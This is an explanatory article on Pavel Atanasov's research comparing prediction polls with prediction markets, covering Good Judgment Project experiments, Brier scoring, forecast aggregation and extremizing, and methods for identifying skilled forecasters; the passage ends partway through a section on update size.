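# Pavel Atanasov on prediction polls, prediction markets and crowd forecasting

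## Prediction markets, prediction polls and the experiment that compared them

Pavel Atanasov is a decision scientist who studies how to get accurate probabilities from a crowd. He works on questions that have a definite answer nobody knows yet, such as whether a certain president will still hold office on 1 May. Often there is too little past data for a statistical model to answer them, so an organiser asks people instead. In a prediction market, people bet against each other and the organiser reads a probability from the price. Atanasov and his colleagues use the term "prediction poll" for a system in which each person states a probability, everyone is scored for accuracy, and a formula combines the answers. In 2017 they published a large randomised experiment that ran the two systems side by side.

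Atanasov earned his doctorate in psychology and decision processes at the University of Pennsylvania in 2012 and stayed there until 2015 as a postdoctoral scholar on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research team. His faculty page at IE University in Spain lists him as co-founder of the company Pytho from 2016 to 2023 and as an assistant professor of decision sciences since 2023. He founded Pytho with Regina Joseph, a futures consultant who had been one of the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters.

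### The tournament

The experiment grew out of a four-year forecasting tournament opened in 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based groups competed to find ways to produce the most accurate probabilities (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The Good Judgment Project, the Pennsylvania entry, won.

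One of its leaders was the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had spent 18 years collecting political experts' forecasts and found them little better than chance, according to *Prediction as sport* (Kingsley, 2015), a working paper for the British innovation foundation Nesta. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock (2014) argued that a tournament pushes people to reconsider their views faster than ordinary debate does, because everyone has to make claims that can turn out plainly wrong. Outside a tournament, forecasters who fail can usually use the wording of their forecasts to avoid admitting it.

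*Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later paper by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), describes the rules in most detail. The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each and 482 resolved questions. Half the questions stayed open for more than 82 days. Each concerned whether an event would happen by a deadline, such as China seizing a disputed shoal or India gaining a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Kingsley reports that questions directly about US affairs were not allowed because, in the early 2000s, critics had accused an earlier government-funded market on Middle East events of letting people bet on deaths.

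The Good Judgment Project recruited its forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, email lists and word of mouth. Everyone needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests, then about an hour of online training. More than 80% were men. Regardless of accuracy, anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate, worth $250 from the second season on. Accurate forecasters also earned a place on a leaderboard and a chance at promotion.

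The project became best known for its superforecasters. At the end of each season, the organisers gave this name to the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group and put them to work together in separate teams the following year. Their combined forecasts beat those of the intelligence community by about 30%, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Atanasov told Kingsley that the project's polls and markets both did well, "but the killer app was the superforecasters." Any test of polls against markets therefore had to keep superforecasters from dominating the comparison.

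### How a market arrives at a probability

In the Good Judgment Project's markets, a contract paid $100 of play money if an event happened and nothing if it did not. Suppose the last trade was at $60. A trader who thinks the event is 75% likely values the contract at $75, so she should buy at $60, for an expected profit of $15 per contract. Someone who thinks the event is 40% likely should sell at the same price, for an expected profit of $20.

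A trader can buy only if someone is willing to sell, though. The market in the 2017 experiment was a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens whenever two offers match. Every trader could see the price history, the six highest offers to buy and the six lowest offers to sell. Suppose the cheapest contracts on offer are at $62, with more at $66 and then nothing below $80. The trader buys the contracts at $62 and $66 but stops there, because $80 is more than she thinks a contract is worth. The last price has moved from $60 to $66, so the market's forecast is now 66%. If she had instead offered to buy at $61 and no one had sold to her, the last price would have stayed at $60.

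A market price is therefore the point where optimists' and pessimists' offers cross, rather than an average of what people think, as *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) explains. How far each trader can move the price depends on how much money they have. Every trader in the project's markets started with $10,000. Those who bet well grew richer and could place larger orders later, while those who bet badly lost the means to move prices.

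Economists have long expected this process to do well. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) traces the expectation to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that knowledge is scattered among individuals and that prices gather it in a way no central planner could. In a prediction market, if the price is too low given what you know, you can profit by buying, which raises the price. The price then reflects your information, even if you never tell anyone. The price can still be accurate when most traders are biased, as long as enough of those who set it at the margin are not. On the strict version of the theory, asking traders what they believe should add nothing, because the price already reflects their beliefs.

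The same 2026 paper also cites evidence in favor of markets. In a comparison with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running election market, came closer to the eventual result 74% of the time. But those were opinion polls, in which people say how they will vote, rather than prediction polls, in which they forecast what will happen and are scored on their forecasts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a market beats a prediction poll.

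### How a poll forecaster states, updates and earns a score

In a prediction poll, a forecaster types in a probability, say 70%, without needing a trading partner or a price to beat. She can change her forecast as often as she likes until the question closes, and her most recent one carries over on days when she does nothing.

The project scored her with the Brier score, a measure of squared error borrowed from weather forecasting. It adds up the squared gap between forecast and outcome for each possible answer. A forecast of 70% yes is also a forecast of 30% no, so if the event happens the score is

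(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

and if it does not happen the score is

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever the outcome.

The error is squared because this gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42. If she reports 90% instead, she will score 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so her expected score worsens to 0.50, the same as if she had reported 50%. In general, if her belief is p and her report is r, her expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(r − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. The second term is zero only when she reports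 what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The project computed a score for every day a question was open and then averaged the daily scores. If a forecaster held 70% for half the life of a question and 90% for the other half, and the event happened, she got the average of 0.18 and 0.02, or 0.10. Moving early in the right direction therefore improved a forecaster's score, and the improvement was larger the longer the question had left to run. Waiting for the answer to become obvious did not work, because the project filled in the days before a forecaster's first entry with the average score of the other active forecasters in her group. A forecaster who skipped a question got that average for the whole question.

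Some poll forecasters worked alone, while others joined teams of up to 15 whose members could share information and argue with one another online. Team members did not have to agree, and each submitted their own forecast. A team's score was the median of its members' scores, so one very accurate member could not make up for weak teammates.

A prediction poll produces many individual probabilities, some recent and some months old, that must be combined into one number. A market does this automatically, but a poll's organiser has to choose a method, and the outcome of the experiment depended heavily on that choice.

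### The experiment

Markets had beaten opinion polls and expert forecasts before, but those comparisons were hard to interpret. Dana and colleagues point out that people choose to trade, and those who do may know more or care more than people who answer surveys. Traders also see what other traders are doing, while survey respondents usually don't see each other's answers. And a price combines opinions in its own way, so a market might win because it draws better information out of people or only because it combines that information better.

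In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned participants to a prediction market, an independent poll or a team poll, to control for differences in who took part in each. More than 2,400 participants made forecasts on 261 events over the tournament's second and third seasons. Traders competed on earnings, and poll forecasters competed on Brier scores.

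The researchers left superforecasters out of the comparison. After each season they moved the new superforecasters into a separate group and replaced them with recruits, so the next season began with a mixture of newcomers and returning forecasters who had not been promoted. They promoted top traders for their earnings and top poll forecasters for their scores, so both the market and the polls lost their best performers.

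*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers combined the forecasts by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then correcting the overall level of confidence.

The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. By the last few weeks before a question resolved, the market and the team polls were about equally accurate, Atanasov and colleagues wrote in 2024. Atanasov had described the same pattern to Kingsley while the tournament was still running, saying that ten months from resolution, markets looked "quite a bit more noisy and less accurate."

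One possible reason is that a bet on a distant event ties up money that a trader could use for several shorter bets in succession. Atanasov told Kingsley that about 5% of traders accounted for half of all trading, and that these busier and more accurate traders preferred questions that would resolve soon. If so, long questions got less attention from the traders best able to price them. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because reluctance to tie up money should mainly have made prices systematically too high or too low. When Dana and colleagues later asked traders in one of the project's markets to state their beliefs alongside their orders, the stated beliefs were better than early prices mainly at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

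### How large a win, and for whom

Atanasov described the result more simply for general readers in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, a Scientific American article written before the 2016 US presidential election. He said that prediction polls had outperformed markets and cut errors by 10 to 20 percent. A hypothetical market that consistently gave the right answer a 68% chance would have a Brier score of 0.20. Cutting that score by 10 to 20 percent would bring it down to between 0.18 and 0.16, equivalent to consistently giving the right answer a 70% to 72% chance. That gain is useful over hundreds of questions but too small to notice on a single one.

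The article explains that algorithms combined the forecasts, but it doesn't mention that the market beat the plain average. It also refers to polls in general, while the abstract of the 2017 paper claims a win only for team polls. Kingsley, reporting early results from the same trial, found that independent polls did about as well as the markets and that only properly aggregated team polls had a similar margin, 12 to 20 percent. The popular figure therefore probably describes the strongest version of the poll, in which people could talk to each other and a formula was tuned to their records, and it would be a mistake to expect the same gain from an ordinary survey.

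Tetlock's own summary was more modest than either. He told Penn Today that in theory markets should "always win", but that the findings suggested a forecasting tournament using surveys could deliver just as much. Even that is hard to reconcile with the theory. If prices already contained everything the crowd knew, a formula applied to a similar crowd's stated opinions should not have beaten them.

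### Why the polls did well

Atanasov offered three explanations in Scientific American. The first was that some people were consistently better at forecasting than others, and a record of about twenty questions was enough to start identifying them. The poll's formula could then give their forecasts more weight. Markets also reward skill, but through accumulated earnings.

He also noted that good forecasters revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. A poll records every revision, so the organiser can use the frequency of updating as a clue to who will do well on a question. In a market, this clue is of no use until frequent updating has produced a profit.

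His remaining explanation concerns how well forecasters judge their own knowledge, and it challenges an argument for markets. Robin Hanson, an economist who has done much to design and promote prediction markets, complained to Kingsley that polls give people little incentive "to focus on the questions they know better." Traders can bet heavily on questions they know well and skip the rest, so the size of a bet should carry information that a probability alone does not. That works only if traders can tell when they know more than others. Atanasov found that poll forecasters who rated themselves expert on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves modestly. In follow-up research, he found that traders often misjudged when to bet large and when to bet small, which may add noise to the price.

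These explanations fit the results, but the experiment did not test them separately. It assigned people to whole systems, and a team poll differs from a market in several ways: its members talk to each other, they see scores instead of profits, and a formula rather than a market price combines their forecasts. The result reversed when the researchers used a weighted average instead of a plain one, which shows that much of the polls' success came from how the forecasts were combined. It is harder to say how much the discussion within teams contributed. Atanasov also allowed that real money and thousands of traders might have improved the market's performance.

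## Combining poll forecasts, and when the result matches a market

After a few months, a prediction poll may hold hundreds of forecasts on a question. Many are out of date, and some come from people who have forecast poorly all year. A plain average counts them all equally. The formula that put team polls ahead in the 2017 experiment corrects for both problems and then pushes the result towards 0 or 1. Dana and colleagues used the same method in their 2019 study and published their settings, so readers can follow the calculation.

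### From many forecasts to one

At any time, Atanasov and his colleagues used only the newest 20% of the forecasts on a question. A forecast made in October about an election in April doesn't reflect a scandal in January, and the forecaster may have stopped visiting the site. A stricter cutoff lets the poll react faster to news, but it leaves fewer people whose errors can cancel out.

Next they scored everyone on the questions that had already resolved and gave each person a weight, from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best. They then raised the weights to the fourth power, the exponent that had worked best in earlier seasons. A weight of 0.5 became 0.0625, a sixteenth of the best forecaster's weight, and the worst forecaster's weight became 0.0001.

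The last step is extremizing. If p is the weighted average, the final forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a controls how far the forecast moves. At a = 1 nothing changes. Dana and colleagues used a = 2, which squares the odds.

There are two reasons to make a crowd's forecast more confident than those of its members. The first is that random error pulls forecasts towards the middle of the scale, since someone who should say 97% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. The second is that each person lacks some of what the others know. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each moves to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, and arrive at 49 to 9, or about 84%. The formula with a = 2 gives the same answer. If they had both read the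 same article, though, 70% would have been right and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

The best value of a therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the Good Judgment Project's final season, Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. Those lower values make sense if teammates had already shared much of what they knew.

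Suppose there are two recent forecasts, 80% from a forecaster with a weight of 1 and 60% from one with a weight of 0.5. Raising the weights to the fourth power gives 1 and 0.0625, so the weighted average is (0.8 + 0.0375) / 1.0625, or 78.8%.

| Method | Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | 78.8% | 0.09 | 1.24 |
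| Weighted and extremized | 93.3% | 0.01 | 1.74 |

Extremizing improves the score by 0.08 when the crowd favours the correct outcome and worsens it by 0.50 when it doesn't. It would improve the average score in this example only if events that the weighted average puts at 79% happened more than about 86% of the time. An organiser needs a set of resolved questions to know whether they do.

### Asking traders what they believe

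In the 2019 study, the same people supplied both the market prices and the poll forecasts. Dana and colleagues took 535 people whom the Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned to a market and required them to state a probability before each order went through. The data covered 113 yes/no questions and about 37,000 orders that led to trades.

Traders earned nothing for stating accurate beliefs, so the researchers checked whether they had taken the request seriously and found that they mostly had. Only 16% of orders contradicted the trader's stated belief, as when someone offers $65 for a contract she says is 45% likely to pay $100. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55).

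The plain average of the beliefs had a Brier score of 0.283, much worse than the market's 0.227. Keeping only the newest 20% improved it to 0.249. Weighting by past accuracy brought it to 0.217, slightly better than the market, and extremizing improved it to 0.210. The final gap between beliefs and prices is about the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% and 66.3%, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

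The researchers also averaged the combined belief with the market price. This average scored 0.210 as well, but it beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions, and the improvement over prices alone was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The prices therefore did not reflect everything the traders knew.

The traders could see the price and the outstanding offers when they stated their beliefs, so those beliefs already drew on the market, which limits what the study can show about polls. It is good evidence that a market's organiser can gain by asking traders what they think. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on whether a poll can work without a market, because its poll forecasters and traders were separate groups.

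Beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271, but prices were slightly ahead in the second half, at 0.185 against 0.191. Beliefs also did better when the bid-ask spread was wide, meaning that the best offer to buy was far below the best offer to sell. The researchers estimated that prices in a market with almost no spread were the better forecast during about the last three months before resolution. With a spread of 20 points, prices were better only in roughly the last week.

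Dana and colleagues tested whether the price missed some information because informed people placed early orders that nobody accepted. Adding the beliefs attached to unmatched orders did not improve the combined forecast, early or late, so the missing information must have come mostly from people whose trades did go through.

### Was the market a fair opponent?

The most serious objection is that the markets were small and used play money, and a price could stay unchanged for days. Dana and colleagues replied that play-money markets had matched real-money ones in earlier research, and that heavy trading can make prices worse if it brings in naive traders. But they conceded that beliefs had helped most where there was little trading.

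Atanasov and colleagues later tested the objection by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people either to a continuous double auction or to a market with an automated market maker. In the second design, created by Robin Hanson, traders deal with a program that always quotes a price, so nobody has to wait for a trading partner. Each purchase raises the price by a set formula. For example, buying 100 contracts in a new market at $50 moved the price to $59.87.

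Over 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211, 14% better than the double auction's 0.245. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life, which is also when polls had beaten it. The following season, the researchers compared the automated market with team polls. Among ordinary forecasters, the polls scored 0.203 with the full formula and 0.228 with a plain average, while the market scored 0.215. When superforecasters were included, the full formula's lead over the market was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

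The objection was largely right, because the polls had beaten one kind of market, and a design better suited to small crowds did about as well as the polls. Some of the remaining gap arose because market prices were not extreme enough. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices from a market of superforecasters, using a = 1.32, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the superforecaster polls' 0.156. Extremizing had not helped prices in the 2019 data, so an organiser would have to test it before relying on it.

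Critics could also say the forecasters were unusual. In the 2019 study, 70% had postgraduate training, and many put a lot of time into the task. Dana and colleagues accepted that asking people may work badly when they don't care about the question or have a reason to mislead.

Older evidence from American football suggests that ordinary respondents can forecast reasonably well, even compared with a large real-money market. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared the Las Vegas betting market with the plain average of forecasts from an online contest. The market's typical error in predicting the final margin was 13.3 points, and the contest's was 0.1 points larger. Online workers paid three cents per forecast, regardless of accuracy, also came close to the market at predicting winners. Football is an easy case for polls, however, because, as Dana and colleagues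 point out, fans see the betting odds all the time and may repeat them.

The researchers tuned the formula on an earlier year's data from other forecasters, not on the answers they were trying to predict. This addresses a third objection, that they tuned it to make polls look good. But a new organiser has no earlier data to tune on. Dropping old forecasts requires no track records, but with that step alone the combined beliefs were less accurate than the market. They became more accurate than the market only when weighted by each person's past accuracy, which requires people to have answered questions that have since resolved.

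### SAGE and a different crowd

Atanasov was on the team behind SAGE, a system that combined human forecasts with those of statistical models, and helped adapt the formula to its new crowd. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes how SAGE performed on 398 questions in a 2019 competition run by IARPA. SAGE's 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and received $20 for each weekly batch of forecasts.

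SAGE kept the newest 40% of forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records, frequent small updates and longer written explanations. Its models mostly projected past data forward, for example to predict an interest rate. In the best version, a model's forecast on that type of question counted as much as those of eight average people. That version also made the combined forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and only slightly more extreme by the end, so extremizing with a = 2, as in the earlier tournament, would have been too strong.

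SAGE's best score was 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of a separate group that used no models. The best-scoring version of SAGE also included that group's human forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the larger crowd and a better formula explain about 97% of the gap, and that putting machine forecasts directly into the final combination explains the rest. Some SAGE forecasters had also seen model predictions before answering. On questions with a strong model, their combined forecasts were about 6% better than those of people who had not, though that effect was not statistically significant on its own.

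The models were more useful for covering many questions with few people. When the researchers randomly deleted some of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less if machine forecasts were included.

Learned weights may also improve on fixed ones. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020), which Atanasov co-authored, Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues used SAGE data to train a neural network that weighted each forecast according to the question, the forecaster and the date. It scored 0.251, better than the standard formula (0.304) and an unweighted average that discounted old forecasts (0.321). But the network was tested on finished questions, with hundreds available for training. During the live competition, Benjamin and colleagues found that most complex methods did worse than simple ones because too few questions had resolved early on.

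### Large real-money markets

The Good Judgment Project's markets were far smaller than Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanges where people now bet real money on elections and other events. Both exchanges forecast the 2024 US elections well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared them with three well-known poll-based statistical models, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the last month of the presidential race, Polymarket scored 0.33 and Kalshi 0.37 on the 0 to 2 scale, while the models scored between 0.48 and 0.50.

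The exchanges' apparently decisive lead comes from a single event. On average they gave Donald Trump a 57% to 60% chance, the models gave him 50% or 51%, and he won. The 56 separate state and district presidential contests are a broader test, and the exchanges' lead there was smaller. Both exchanges scored about 0.08, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for the two models that covered those contests. As with the Iowa Electronic Markets, beating opinion polls is also little evidence of how the exchanges would compare with prediction polls.

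Crane and Strumpf's results also support the idea that markets need money to work well. Kalshi's 24 contracts on individual House districts opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000 in total. On these contracts, the one model that made district forecasts beat Kalshi, 0.38 to 0.48. Disease markets have a similar problem. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that Polymarket did worse than most of the individual models forecasting US flu hospitalisations for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For measles, it did worse than a simple projection of past case counts. Trading in a typical week was only $15,000 to $25,000. In one early flu market, traders collectively put almost 8% of their probability on impossible totals, lower than the number already recorded.

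Trading volume alone does not show which market is most accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. PredictIt had the highest share of markets that pointed towards the right outcome and Polymarket the lowest, even though PredictIt is small and limits how much each trader can stake. Crane and Strumpf found the reverse in the presidential race. The exchanges listed different contracts, and a measure that ignores how far prices were from 50% can easily rank them differently from the Brier score.

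Markets have also beaten professional forecasters at predicting the next day's high temperature. According to *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), Kalshi's prices were more accurate than public forecasts in nearly every city, especially where forecasters had to predict when a winter cold front would arrive.

Even heavily traded prices may need correcting. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices were usually too close to 50% when an event was far in the future. More than a month out, a contract at 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 75%. Le's measure of this bias works like the exponent a, but with a separate adjustment for any general lean towards yes or no. For political contracts it averaged 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. Short-term weather prices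 were too extreme, so no single correction would suit every market. Many of the trades concerned the same events, so they provide less evidence than 292 million independent trades would.

*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* is the closest thing to a contest between a prediction poll and a large real-money market. In it, Karvetski, Good Judgment Inc's data scientist, compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.102 to Polymarket's 0.126 (lower is better). The gap is meaningful, but 25 decisions is a small sample, and Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. The panel was also hand-picked, and an ordinary crowd might not have done as well.

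### Choosing a poll, a market or both

A poll makes most sense when questions will take months to resolve, participants are few, and the organiser already has a record of who has been accurate. Participants also need to have no reason to distort their answers, which may not be the case when a company asks staff about their own project's deadline.

A market is the better choice when there is no track record for weighting forecasters, or when a question is close to resolution and many people are trading on it. With a small crowd, the organiser should use an automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues advise against a double auction with five or fewer ordinary forecasters per question, which would rule it out for most organisations running their own forecasts.

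Anyone who runs a market can easily add a poll by asking traders for a probability with each order. They may need to ask only early in each question. In a simulation by Dana and colleagues, using stated beliefs only in the first 30 days of each question improved the market's score from 0.227 to 0.218, about half the gain from using them throughout.

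## Finding the people whose forecasts deserve more weight

Weighting people by past accuracy requires a track record, but an organiser may have only a few weeks of forecasts with no outcomes yet, or just a list of applicants. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed ways to find skilled forecasters in all of these situations and sorted the evidence into five kinds: past accuracy, closeness to the crowd's forecast, behaviour on the forecasting site, psychological tests and expertise.

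The review collected 89 correlations from 16 manuscripts, but the studies used different questions, people and measures of accuracy. To make the results comparable, Atanasov and Himmelstein recalculated the main measures for 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who had worked alone. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves, calculated a measure from one half and compared it with accuracy on the other. They also adjusted the Brier scores for difficulty so that forecasters would not appear more skilled because they had chosen easy questions.

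| Kind of evidence | Sign of a better forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Good Brier scores on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd | All forecasts near the crowd's | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd | First forecasts near the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Behaviour | Small updates | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Psychological tests | High scores on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
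| Psychological tests | Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Expertise | High scores on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Expertise | Calling oneself an expert | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0 means a measure is no help in ranking forecasters, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. If skill roughly follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 gives a forecaster in the better half on one set of questions about a 77% chance of being in the better half on the other. At 0.27, the chance is 59%.

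### How long a record has to be

Brier scores contain a lot of luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is always ten percentage points off. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and the weaker forecaster says 60%. The weaker forecaster scores better by 0.18 if the event happens and worse by 0.22 if it doesn't. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.02 per question, while luck moves the gap by about 0.2 in either direction. Over 100 questions, the typical effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.02, and the weaker forecaster still gets the better average score 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, that falls to 2%.

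The Good Judgment Project could wait for a season of more than 100 questions before it promoted anyone. Even then, rankings changed a lot from year to year. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, in the research behind *Crowd Prediction Systems*, poll forecasters' ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. For market traders, ranked by earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18.

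This weakens one argument for markets, that they reward skill by giving successful traders more money to bet with. Earnings also depend on when people trade, how much they stake and who takes the other side, so two traders with equally good beliefs can earn very different amounts. An organiser looking for talented forecasters will probably learn more from a season of polling than from trading over the same period.

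Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the choice of people may matter more than the choice between a poll and a market. In the scores given earlier, the gap between the superforecasters' market and the ordinary forecasters' market was more than three times as large as the gap between the ordinary forecasters' market and their poll.

The best forecasters stood out mainly by giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, a skill called discrimination. Most forecasters were already fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, so calibration separated them less.

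### Scoring people before the outcome is known

Proxy scoring measures how far a forecast is from the crowd's. To see why that might indicate skill, take the earlier formula for the expected Brier score and put an event's true probability, t, in place of the forecaster's belief. If she forecasts p, the only part of the score she controls is 2(p − t)². Nobody knows t, but a crowd's combined forecast, c, is usually closer to it than most individual forecasts are. A proxy score therefore uses c instead:

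2(p − c)².

If the crowd's forecast is 80%, someone who says 70% scores 0.02 and someone who says 40% scores 0.32. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. Random errors in the crowd's forecast affect everyone's score about equally over many questions. But the method fails when the crowd leans consistently in the wrong direction, because it then penalises the people who don't.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, introduced the method for cases where waiting is impractical, such as when an intelligence agency has to decide whom to hire before enough geopolitical questions have resolved. When they compared pairs of forecasters using proxy scores from 30 questions, the forecaster with the better score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

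In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis, proxy scores predicted accuracy better than any other measure that doesn't require knowing outcomes. Even when calculated from first forecasts alone, which an organiser can score within days of posting a question, they had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein built the crowd's forecast with a standard formula they had not tuned for this purpose, so a better formula might make the scores more predictive.

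These forecasters could not see each other's answers, and the project rewarded them based on their Brier scores. The result would not carry over to a site that displays the crowd's forecast and rewards people for agreeing with it, because anyone could get a perfect proxy score by copying that forecast. In reciprocal scoring, a related method for questions that won't resolve for decades, people are openly asked to predict others' forecasts.

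Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, found similar results in a smaller study. They asked 175 people to forecast 11 events five times each, three weeks apart. They then tried all 462 ways of dividing the events into a set of five and a set of six. Proxy scores on one set had an average correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on the other. Small groups of forecasters chosen by proxy score, and sometimes single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. The scores were slightly better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones.

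A forecaster who knows something the crowd doesn't will look bad until the outcome is known. A contribution score can then identify such people by measuring how much worse the crowd's forecast would have been without each person. If 19 equally skilled people make the same forecast and a twentieth has different information, removing one of the 19 changes the crowd's forecast little, but removing the twentieth may make it much worse.

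A reasonable forecast can score badly after an unlikely event. To address this, *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines outcomes with crowd forecasts. The method uses outcomes to identify which forecasters to trust, then scores each person against the best combination of the others' forecasts. In a simple version, the organiser averages the forecasts of the most accurate few per cent and scores everyone against that average. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's later scores and ranks better than ordinary scores did.

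Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that contests with only a few winners give people a reason to misreport their forecasts. An honest forecast gives the best expected score, but an exaggerated one can give a better chance of finishing first. The Good Judgment Project promoted only its top 2%, so its forecasters also had some reason to exaggerate.

Atanasov has continued to work on finding skilled forecasters faster, including in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (2023), a working paper with Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock.

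### Frequent, small updates

The most detailed evidence on behaviour comes from *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues. They studied the same 515 forecasters on 481 questions and measured separately how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they re-entered their existing number.

One of their examples is a question about whether Bashar al-Assad would stop being president of Syria by a certain date. A forecaster enters 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9%. The second entry is a confirmation. The two changes are 20 and 36 points, so her average update is 28. She has made three distinct forecasts, counting the first.

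The average person made two distinct forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time. These habits were very stable. How often people updated on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they updated on the other half, and the correlation for the size of their updates was 0.79. An organiser can therefore learn how someone updates from fewer questions than it takes to measure their accuracy.

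Atanasov and colleagues then used each person's habits on one half of the questions to predict their accuracy on the other half, repeating the random split 50 times. Accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates and rarely confirmed old forecasts. The model predicted a Brier score of 0.36 for someone with average habits and no training. It predicted 0.33 if that person moved about 10 points at a time instead of 20, and 0.39 if they moved 31 points. The difference in scores between frequent and infrequent updaters was about as large.

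When the researchers divided people at the median on update size and frequency, those who made small, frequent updates scored 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. People who made large, frequent updates scored 0.374, and those who made small, infrequent ones scored 0.394.

Making small updates and updating often indicate different strengths. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, and so had less to correct. They scored higher on reasoning tests but did not seem to put in more effort. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else and improved as a question went on. They logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics.

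An increase of one standard deviation in update size went with an accuracy score 0.098 worse, but only 0.024 worse once the model included past accuracy. Update size is therefore most useful before enough questions have resolved for an organiser to judge forecasters on their accuracy.

The link between small updates and accuracy is also less general than the main result suggests. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were about whether an event would happen by a deadline, and it did not. On the remaining questions, the link was not statistically significant, though only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not hold where news comes in large jumps, as it does in sport or clinical trials.

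### Why smaller updates are not the way to improve

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller updates by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. With changes 30% larger, the forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. With changes 30% smaller, she would have gone to 39% and then to about 14%.

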